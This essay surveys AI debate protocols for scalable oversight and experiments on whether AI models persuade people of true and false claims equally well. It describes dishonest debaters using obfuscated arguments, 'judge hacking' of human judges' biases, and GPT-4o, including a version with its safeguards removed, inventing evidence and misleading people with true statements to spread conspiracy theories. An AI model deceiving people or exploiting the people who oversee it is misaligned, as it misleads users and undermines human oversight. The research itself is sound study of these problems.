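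Some work on debate assumes that being right gives a debater an advantage and asks how to exploit it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) assumes that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. With the right rules, a politician listening to two rival economists can learn roughly how many supporting examples each had to choose from. This approach is reasonable when the false side has few good examples, but less promising if a chatbot can find dozens of presentable claims for any position.

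### How AI debate is meant to work

Computer scientists were working on a different problem, how to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a five-step game in which two systems compete to convince a human.

1. Both systems see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
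4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to choose whichever system said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each of them for winning.

After training, users can stop at step 2, because the systems should have learned to open with answers that they can defend.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it holds, they hope the best strategy for both systems will be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The claim offers no protection in one-sided persuasion, where the audience hears from no opponent who could refute a lie.

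The systems in this game also choose their own sides, whereas a persuasion symmetry test assigns them. A well-trained system would decline to defend a false answer. For experiments, however, the paper recommends making one debater lie to see whether the honest one wins. This is closer to a symmetry test, but with an opponent.

The first example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge prefers it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to say that could change the judge's mind. They shouldn't stop just because the judge feels certain, since she would have felt sure of Bali before she heard about the passport.

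Alice and Bob follow one line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and each picks the strongest reply available at every turn. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would in effect be admitting that Bali had beaten Alaska. The judge therefore sees a tiny part of the whole argument, but two able opponents chose that part.

A second example, about counting prime numbers, shows more exactly how a dispute can narrow. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them herself. Alice has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half whose figure is false, and Alice must divide that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are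 arguing over a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice's total had been correct, she could have given correct figures in every round, and Bob would have had no false figure to pick.

In a 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues describe the power of this method using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. A judge who can only check a proposed answer and its supporting evidence can handle problems in the class NP. The same judge watching a debate between perfect players can handle problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes working out perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far.

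### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting debate works because Bob always knows which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges in which debaters often didn't know which part of an argument was wrong.

Their team had already found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics. One was paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are each true. An honest debater who could only challenge individual statements couldn't counter it, so the team added a way to challenge the overall impression. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew must contain a mistake, though neither knew where it was.

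Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that these factors exist picks some number X and argues that there are none below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't reliably say which, because she can't factor the number. She can prove by another route that factors exist and say that his argument must contain a mistake she can't find. But he can say the same about her proof, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

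In this case a judge might see that the honest proof is much easier to check than the dishonest one. Judges had no such clue in the physics problems the team used. A dishonest debater also doesn't need much knowledge to make these arguments. He picks a supporting claim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. He then finds further claims to support that one, and so on. If his answer is false, he will collect many false premises without knowing which they are.

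Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false and ruins the argument, and the judge has time to check ten at random. She will find nothing wrong 99% of the time, compared with 100% if every step were true. A clean check therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 in favour of the argument being sound, which is almost no evidence.

The honest side also can't always avoid long arguments. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers that they couldn't defend in a reasonable time using steps a layperson could check. An expert's confidence may rest on years of seeing similar cases. This somewhat supports Scott Alexander's worry that a true position can be harder to put into words than a false one.

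### Arguments that can survive a mistake

A later protocol avoided the problem by abandoning the step-by-step narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed how an honest debater with limited computing power could always win, but the protocol requires the debaters to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

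*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to smaller claims but changes who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins.

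Bob can now answer the 1,000-step argument without locating the false step. He can give every step a 99.9% probability of being true, which amounts to expecting one mistake somewhere. Alice must then show that one of those probabilities is clearly wrong, but she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

But an honest Alice could lose in the same way. If all 1,000 steps were true and her conclusion needed every one of them, Bob's small doubts might still add up to a serious objection. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not have large effects on the conclusion. Alice also has to be able to find a stable argument made up of parts that the debaters can resolve. When no such argument exists, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. An honest Bob wins on average against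 a dishonest Alice with or without stability, and needs only computing effort comparable to hers.

So the protocol protects people from false conclusions by giving up on some true ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. It also claims to mitigate the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, illustrate the stability assumption with an example. Alice is defending a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 are correct and support the assumption. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random,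 and about a 95% chance if he checks ten.

Now suppose she claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One bad paper would overturn the majority, and a random check would have only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. Under the new protocol, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he shows this.

The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee that holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on these problems if it uses human judgments without assuming anything about how people reach them.

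### When judges share a mistake

A person has to decide the last small question, however far a debate narrows. If people made only random mistakes, researchers could ask several of them and take a majority vote, but that doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. The 2018 debate paper raised the possibility that Alice could open with a falsehood the judge believed, and that nothing Bob said would change the judge's mind.

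Skilled debaters can make a judge's rare errors matter a great deal. Suppose a judge would answer 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. She is 99% reliable on a question picked at random, but a debater who can steer the dispute towards one of the other ten will convince her of a false claim.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial defence that assumes judges are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, without assuming which ones. Bob may then overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds up. Irving warns that the questions at the end of debates may be very unlike the ones people normally answer, so a low error rate on ordinary questions may not be much reassurance.

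In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the error rate, since many of the questions have no ground truth to compare the judges' answers with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes get more accurate answers, which would give researchers some idea of the rate.

Theoretical work from 2026 offers similarly conditional guarantees. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a method in which a person questions a single AI system and accepts its answer only after it passes a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly, and the user must supply limits for both. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for an AI system exploiting a judge's prior beliefs,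 intuitions and biases. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debate training with current models and protocols can be expected to produce judge hacking unless the designers restrict what the debaters can do.

For disputed moral questions, researchers have no agreed answers from which to estimate a judge's error rate.

### A promise worth ten pounds

Take the question of whether it is wrong to break a promise to prevent a slightly greater harm. Nadia has promised her colleague Tom a lift to work on Saturday, and without it he will lose a shift worth £100. That morning she learns that a stranger nearby will lose a shift worth £110 unless she drives him instead. She can't take both men, and they are equally well off.

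Alice answers that it would be wrong to let Tom down, and Bob answers that it would not. Alice first says that Tom turned down another lift because he trusted Nadia. Bob denies it, and Tom's messages show that nobody else had offered. Alice then says that Nadia's other colleagues will stop relying on her, but none of them know about the promise. So far the debate has gone much like the one about Bali, with each disagreement leading to something the judge can check.

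Then Bob says £110 is more than £100 and there is nothing else to consider. Alice replies that the promise counts for something in itself. Bob thinks promises matter only because breaking them usually hurts people, and he says the figures already include Tom's loss. Alice describes a man who promised a dying friend he would tend his grave, then stopped when it became inconvenient. Nobody suffered, but many people would feel he had done wrong. Bob says this feeling is a useful habit that misfires in unusual cases. He then asks whether Nadia should still drive Tom if that meant the stranger would lose a hand. Alice admits Nadia should not. The promise must therefore have limited weight, and they still have to settle whether it is worth more or less than £10.

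In the prime-counting debate the judge could test the last number, but here she has nothing to check and can only ask herself how bad it seems to break a promise. If she feels strongly about promises, she will side with Alice; otherwise she will side with Bob. The verdict mostly reflects the intuition she already had, and repeating the debate with 200 judges would show how common each intuition was.

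The newer protocols don't avoid this problem. If the promise is worth £11, Nadia should drive Tom, and if it is worth £9, she should drive the stranger. Any argument that depends on so small a difference is too sensitive for these protocols, whichever side makes it. They would work better if the stranger stood to lose £5,000, because the case for helping him would hold even with a large error about the weight of the promise. But they would still depend on the judge being right that a promise does not outweigh everything else.

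Irving and his co-authors allow a debater to win by admitting ignorance and showing that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Someone could make the same argument about promises and lost wages, and it might be the most honest answer. But Irving and his co-authors point out that debate would be useless if this strategy always won.

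A debate could still help by showing the judge that her own views conflict. She may side with Alice about the lift and yet admit that she would happily cancel lunch with a friend to save a stranger £10. She can confirm that she holds both views, and she then has to give one up or find a relevant difference between the cases, though she can't work out which from the conflict alone. Other moral disputes are mostly factual. If two people agree that it is wrong to cause serious suffering for a small benefit, and disagree only about whether sows suffer in narrow crates, they can limit their debate to evidence about pigs.

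Irving and his co-authors were cautious about questions of value. They tried a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. Lying was extremely difficult in informal play, because the dispute kept narrowing until one pixel could settle it. But they wrote that someone could easily believe debate works for cats and dogs and remain sceptical that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether people would be "convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments". More recently, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* cautioned that tasks involving value judgments may behave differently from the ones it tested.

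The 2018 paper proposes an experiment in which researchers pick a subject where people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then see whether the bias shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three. The authors thought questions about fairness might be suitable. The experiment could work where people already agree on what counts as bias, for instance if judges give the same job application a lower score under a different name. It wouldn't help with Nadia's promise, because people who disagree about the promise will also disagree about which moral sentiment is wrong, and on some metaethical views neither is.

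## Experiments that argue both sides of a factual question

On a factual question, researchers know which side is right, so a persuasion symmetry test can check directly whether that side persuades people more. If true claims have little advantage even here, where listeners could in principle look up the answer, the woman with the chatbot has less reason to expect a large advantage when the question is whether buying bacon is wrong.

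### For and against a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had room to rise or fall.

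The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost no requests. The second used the standard model. In both, the instructions allowed GPT-4o to lie and invent evidence whichever side it argued. The third used the standard model with a truth constraint, which allowed it to make only accurate claims.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in belief when GPT-4o argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
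|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| 2. Standard model | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| 3. Truth constraint | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o convinced people of false theories about as effectively as it dissuaded them. A shift of about 12 points is therefore about as likely when it argues for the false side as when it argues for the true side (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

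Someone who judged the two sides by how good the conversation felt would also have leaned slightly towards the false one. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the arguments as stronger than did those who heard the case against, and said they had learned more new information. They found the AI more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more.

Very large changes of mind were split less evenly between the two groups. About 16% of people who heard the true side moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the false side. A shift that large therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of whichever side the AI argued, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in that side from 50% to 67%. But most people in both groups moved less than that, and for them the ratio is 84/92, or slightly below 1.

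It is also unclear whether truth caused the difference, because the true side in these experiments was always the one against the conspiracy theory. People may find it easier to drop a suspicion completely than to adopt one completely, regardless of the facts. GPT-4o may also have seen more polished rebuttals of famous conspiracy theories than polished defences of them. The design can't separate these explanations from a truth advantage, and either effect could just as well have hidden a truth advantage in the average results.

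People who had heard the false side then talked to an AI that corrected what the first one had told them. They typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. This fits the idea that hearing both cases can be informative when each is equally persuasive alone. The two sides were not evenly matched, though, because the correcting AI had read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and spoke last.

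### What the truth constraint did

The second and third experiments used the same model, so comparing them gives a good idea of what the truth constraint changed. The case for the theories lost more than half of its effect while the case against them lost very little, which opened a gap of 6.4 points between the two.

Part of that gap arose because GPT-4o did not always argue for the side it was given. It really tried to in 99.5% of conversations when told to argue against the theory, but in only 85.2% when told to argue for it. The researchers read 60 of the conversations in which it failed to argue for the theory, and found that it had often started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in the conversations where it failed to argue for the theory. Without them, the average increase would be roughly 8 points rather than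 4.8.

Comparing that 8 with the full 11.2 on the other side would still be unfair. The theories that GPT-4o wouldn't defend were probably the weakest, and so perhaps the easiest to argue against. Dropping them from only one side would give the other an advantage. The researchers therefore generated the model's reply to the opposite instruction in each conversation, and kept only the 740 cases in which it would have argued for either side. The true side still led by 3.1 points.

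So roughly half of the gap came from the model changing sides, and half from weaker arguments when it argued the side it was assigned. The evidence for the weaker arguments is fairly thin, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 6.1 points and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

A weaker argument for a false theory is a truth advantage, but when the model switches sides, the listener is relying on its testimony. That testimony is useful if the model's view is right, as it generally is about whether NASA faked the moon landings.

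### Misleading people with true statements

Even under the truth constraint, GPT-4o still increased belief in false theories. It did this largely by paltering.

Suppose a chatbot is arguing that President Kennedy was killed as the result of a conspiracy. It can say, accurately, that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that he probably was. It can leave out that the committee relied heavily on a sound recording, and that a National Academy of Sciences panel examined the recording in 1982 and rejected the committee's interpretation of it. A listener who looked up the committee's conclusion would find that the chatbot had reported it correctly, but she wouldn't know to look for the panel's finding unless she had already heard of it.

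To see how far the false side depended on lies, the researchers had an automated system pick out the factual claims in each conversation and score their accuracy from 0 to 100. The version of GPT-4o without safeguards was free to invent things, yet only about a quarter of its claims for the conspiracy theories scored below 40, compared with about an eighth of the claims against them. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations in which the AI argued for a theory, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

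These conversations show that an AI can make a persuasive case for a false conclusion without making many false claims. However, they were not a random sample, and conversations arguing for a theory will tend to be accurate when many true facts seem to support it.

Paltering also limits what companies can achieve by fact-checking a model's output, because each claim passes the check even though the overall impression is wrong. The participants here had no honest debater to challenge that impression, unlike the judges in Barnes and Christiano's tests.

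### Newer models

GPT-4o was first released in 2024, and results for it may not carry over to the systems people use now. The same team later ran a fourth experiment on 1,272 people with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model had its normal safeguards and, as in the first two experiments, was allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Shift towards the theory when arguing for it | Shift away when arguing against | Attempt rate for the false side | False claims when assigned the false side |
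|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88% | 89% |

These three models moved people further than GPT-4o had, but they differed in which side they argued better. Gemini did 9 points better with the true side, Claude did somewhat better with the false side, and Grok did about equally well with both. A researcher who tested only one model could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether truth is an advantage in general. Claude was also the most effective of the three on the false side while making the fewest false claims, so willingness to lie can't explain the differences between them.

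GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued for a conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was told to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Nobody had given it a truth constraint in this experiment, so the behaviour must have come from how OpenAI built the model. A user of GPT-5.2 therefore has some protection that users of the other three models lack, but it depends on the company's decision, and she can't easily tell from one conversation whether she has it.

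The fourth experiment also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After hearing the true side, the share of people who would post something supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post something against it rose by 22. The false side had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share of supportive posts by about 9 points, but neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini produced no clear change.

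The same conversations gave a nearly even result for private belief and a very uneven one for public statements. The gap was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved in the AI's direction, so differences in who was convinced can't fully explain it. People may be more careful about posting something that could turn out to be false and embarrass them. The posts were an exercise and nobody published them, but the result suggests that a persuasion symmetry test can come out differently depending on what it counts as persuasion.

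### Quizzes with money at stake

General-knowledge questions avoid one weakness of the conspiracy experiments, because the right answer isn't always a denial. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz. The 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older Anthropic model) or one of 354 human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. For each question, the persuader had to promote either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random.

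Quiz takers chose the answer Claude promoted 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%. Much of this apparent advantage for truth has nothing to do with persuasion, because people working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Quiz takers would therefore have chosen a persuader's assigned answer about 70% of the time when it was right and about 30% of the time when it was wrong, even if the persuader had said nothing.

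Comparing each group with the people who worked alone removes this problem:

| Persuader | Right answers when promoting the truth | Right answers when promoting a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |

On this measure, the humans did as much good when they helped people as harm when they misled them, and Claude did slightly more harm than good. But at most 29.8% of answers could change from wrong to right, while 70.2% could change from right to wrong. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and made wrong about 22% of those that would otherwise have been right, so by these rates the true side had an advantage of nearly two to one.

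Depending on the calculation, the same experiment shows a large advantage for truth, a slight disadvantage or a moderate advantage. The last figure is the most appealing because it accounts for the different amounts of room to persuade people in each direction, but it also reflects what people knew beforehand. Many people who answer a question correctly alone know the answer and are hard to talk out of it. Their resistance doesn't show that true claims sound better to someone who has no idea of the answer.

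Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and found a similar pattern. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 8.3 points from 75.3%, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 17.5 points.

Quiz takers also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. With each further question, their agreement with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points when it argued for a wrong answer, but did not reliably fall when it argued for a right one. One likely reason is that they noticed Claude arguing for answers they knew were wrong. After a question on which they had remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their overall agreement with it was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. DeepSeek's persuasiveness declined similarly, while the human persuaders' did not. A listener who knows some of the answers can use them to judge how far to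 trust the AI on the others.

### When listeners can't tell how often the AI is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested for a truth advantage more directly. They chose 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts that students answered correctly only about half the time. In their first experiment, 123 students answered all 30 and then discussed five with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model. In the fifth conversation, GPT-4.5 always argued against the student's answer to a question they had felt unsure about. About half of the students had been right. Every student therefore started out disagreeing with the AI, which removes the problem of unequal room to be persuaded.

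GPT-4.5 persuaded 76% of students when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 60 students on each side, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for truth, but the observed difference favored the wrong answer. The students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21% to 76%, while the share who were right did not improve, going from 51% to 47%.

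Over four experiments, Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only when people started out very confident in their answer. This fits the quiz results. Confident people who are right often have a good reason in mind and can hold on to it, while those who are wrong may have made a mistake that the AI can point out. People with no firm view seem to have nothing to test the argument against.

The other main finding was that people learned whether an AI was reliable only when the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, people followed an AI that was always right 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without it, the AI that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, even though people had several conversations in a row with the same AI.

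This seems to conflict with the quiz, in which people did grow warier of Claude. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Quiz takers working alone were right 70% of the time, so they often knew enough to catch a false claim, while the students were close to guessing. The woman with the chatbot is probably closer to the students' position, because nobody reveals the right answer to a moral question afterwards.

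At least one experiment has found an advantage for deception. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes a test in which 1,199 people read an AI system's verdict on whether a news headline was true, with an explanation. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, for both true and false headlines. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. Participants read a single explanation and could not question it. The result is weak evidence that deception is generally more persuasive, but it adds to the reasons for doubting that honest arguments reliably persuade people more than deceptive ones.

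### Why more persuasive models were less accurate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes an AI persuasive and how much of what it said was true. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to move them towards an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. An automated fact-checker scored 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

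Most of the claims were true. About 81% scored above 50 out of 100 for accuracy. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- Telling a model to give facts and evidence, instead of simply to be as persuasive as possible, raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. With this kind of instruction, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.
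- The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it pick the best of at least a dozen candidates at each turn. For open models, meaning those that anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

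Across all the experiments, false claims had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information. It made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to give facts, but it was no more persuasive. The most persuasive methods made models produce many more claims, and a model that has to produce a lot of claims quickly seems to run out of good ones.

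When the researchers trained models on transcripts of earlier successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. So a company could in principle make a model more accurate without making it much less persuasive. But if the company rewards the model only for changing minds, the reward won't discourage false claims.

If false claims add nothing to persuasion, as this result suggests, the truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments should not have weakened the case for the conspiracy theories so much. The test with Llama may have been too mild, since the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The subject probably matters too. An AI can find dozens of relevant true facts for either side of a debate about a tax rise, so it gains little by inventing more. But an AI arguing that the moon landings were faked runs out of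 true facts much sooner, and the truth constraint then rules out much of what else it could say.

If this is right, a truth constraint helps the true side only when the accurate facts are mostly on that side. Conspiracy theories are close to an ideal case, because the dispute is about whether something happened and the evidence overwhelmingly favours one answer. The political issues had no known right answer, so the researchers could score the accuracy of each claim but couldn't tell whether the AI had moved people towards the truth.

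### A truth constraint on an argument about bacon

Together, these experiments give little sign that the true side has an advantage on average when an AI can say anything to someone without a firm view. They give better evidence that the true side gains an advantage when the AI has to avoid false statements.

Suppose she asks it to argue that buying factory-farmed meat is acceptable, and its instructions allow only accurate claims. It can tell her that pork is a good source of protein, that cheap meat helps families on low incomes, and that many jobs depend on the industry. It can then say that human interests matter more than those of pigs. It can't tell her that pigs feel no pain, or that every country has banned narrow crates for sows. If asked to argue the opposite, it can describe those crates accurately and say that a pig's suffering matters as much as a similar amount of human suffering.

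The constraint makes the woman less likely to be wrong about farming. But each side still has plenty of true facts, and no fact-checker can score the most important statement in either argument. In the conspiracy experiments, the automated system first separated factual claims from rhetoric and opinion, then checked only the factual claims. In the woman's conversation, it would check the claims about protein and crates and set aside the two sentences about how much a pig matters.

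## Experiments that argue both sides of a moral question

Researchers can have an AI argue both sides of a moral question and compare how much each argument changes people's opinions, even though they can't score the woman's new opinion about bacon as they would a quiz answer. Several teams have done this, mostly to find out whether AI influences moral judgment at all, so some of their designs lack measurements that a persuasion symmetry test needs.

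### One life or five

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five others. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and repeated the question in different words, starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

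They then asked Americans to judge one of two well-known cases. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the switch case, a person can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge (or footbridge) case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, which will kill him. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

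Each participant first read one of ChatGPT's answers, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. In the bridge case, when the label named ChatGPT, 63% of those advised to sacrifice one person thought it right to push, compared with 25% of those given the opposite advice. When the label named a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also influenced judgments in the switch case.

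These gaps show that the advice mattered, but not how much each side contributed, because every participant read some advice. If 25% would have approved of pushing without any advice, ChatGPT's advice against it had no effect and its advice in favour accounts for the whole gap. A persuasion symmetry test needs a group that reads neither side, or a rating from each person before they read the advice.

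The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned in advance, analysed only the 767 who could later say correctly who had advised them and which side the advice supported. People who couldn't recall the advice were presumably less affected by it, so the effect on the whole group was probably smaller than in those analysed.

Participants also underestimated the influence of the advice. About 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments they thought they would have made still differed depending on which advice they had read. The woman with the chatbot may also misjudge how much it influenced her.

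### Two systems with opposite principles

Krügel and colleagues gave each person one piece of advice. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas with an AI that took the same moral approach throughout. They built two systems on GPT-4o, one that reasoned from deontology and one that reasoned from utilitarianism. Deontology is the view that morality consists in following certain rules and duties, so an act can be wrong even if it would have the best results. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In the dispute over Nadia's promise, Alice argued like a deontologist and Bob like a utilitarian.

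A single dilemma can't show how strongly someone leans towards each view. A man who would push the stranger may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or he may have little objection to harming someone. To separate these possibilities, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013.

Ten of the 20 dilemmas are incongruent, meaning that a harmful act would produce the best outcome and the two views conflict. The other ten are congruent. They describe similar harm with less benefit, so both views reject it. The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. When she doesn't, she rejects the harm on principle with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. This gives two equations:

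rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

The utilitarian inclination, U, is the first rate minus the second. The deontological inclination, D, is the second rate divided by 1 − U.

Suppose one man rejects the harm in nine of the ten congruent dilemmas and six of the ten incongruent ones. His U is 0.9 − 0.6, or 0.3, and his D is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A second man rejects it in only three congruent dilemmas and one incongruent one. His U is only 0.2 and his D about 0.13, because he usually accepts harm even when the outcome doesn't justify it. On the incongruent dilemmas alone, he would look like a committed utilitarian, since he accepts nine of the ten harmful acts that lead to a better outcome.

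The first study had 124 participants. They answered all 20 dilemmas alone, then a week later discussed each one with their assigned system before answering again. They exchanged about 49 messages with it on average, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks later, they answered the dilemmas alone again. The table gives their average scores, standardised so that 0 is about average and a difference of 1 is about one standard deviation.

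| System | Inclination measured | Before | With the AI | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Outcome-based | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The two systems had nearly equal effects. The rule-based system raised the deontological inclination by 0.83, and the outcome-based system raised the utilitarian inclination by 0.84. In both cases, the average change accounted for 43% of the variation within people (partial eta squared = 0.43). Neither system significantly changed the opposite inclination.

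Two weeks later, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. Only the decline in the deontological inclination was statistically significant, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian one may be more durable. This is weak evidence for a difference, because the declines were similar (0.23 and 0.16). With groups of about 60 people, one such decline can easily be significant when the other is not.

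The first study also had no group that answered the dilemmas twice without an AI. Because the researchers assigned people to the systems at random, the finding that the systems pushed people apart still holds, but it is less certain that the two systems had equally strong effects. If answering the dilemmas a second time makes people slightly more utilitarian whatever they discuss, the outcome-based system's shift would look too large and the rule-based system's too small.

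### Equal shifts with unequal consequences

The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that answered the dilemmas without an AI. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based system scored 0.63 higher on deontological inclination, and people who talked to the outcome-based system scored 0.61 higher on utilitarian inclination, so the shifts were again almost equal.

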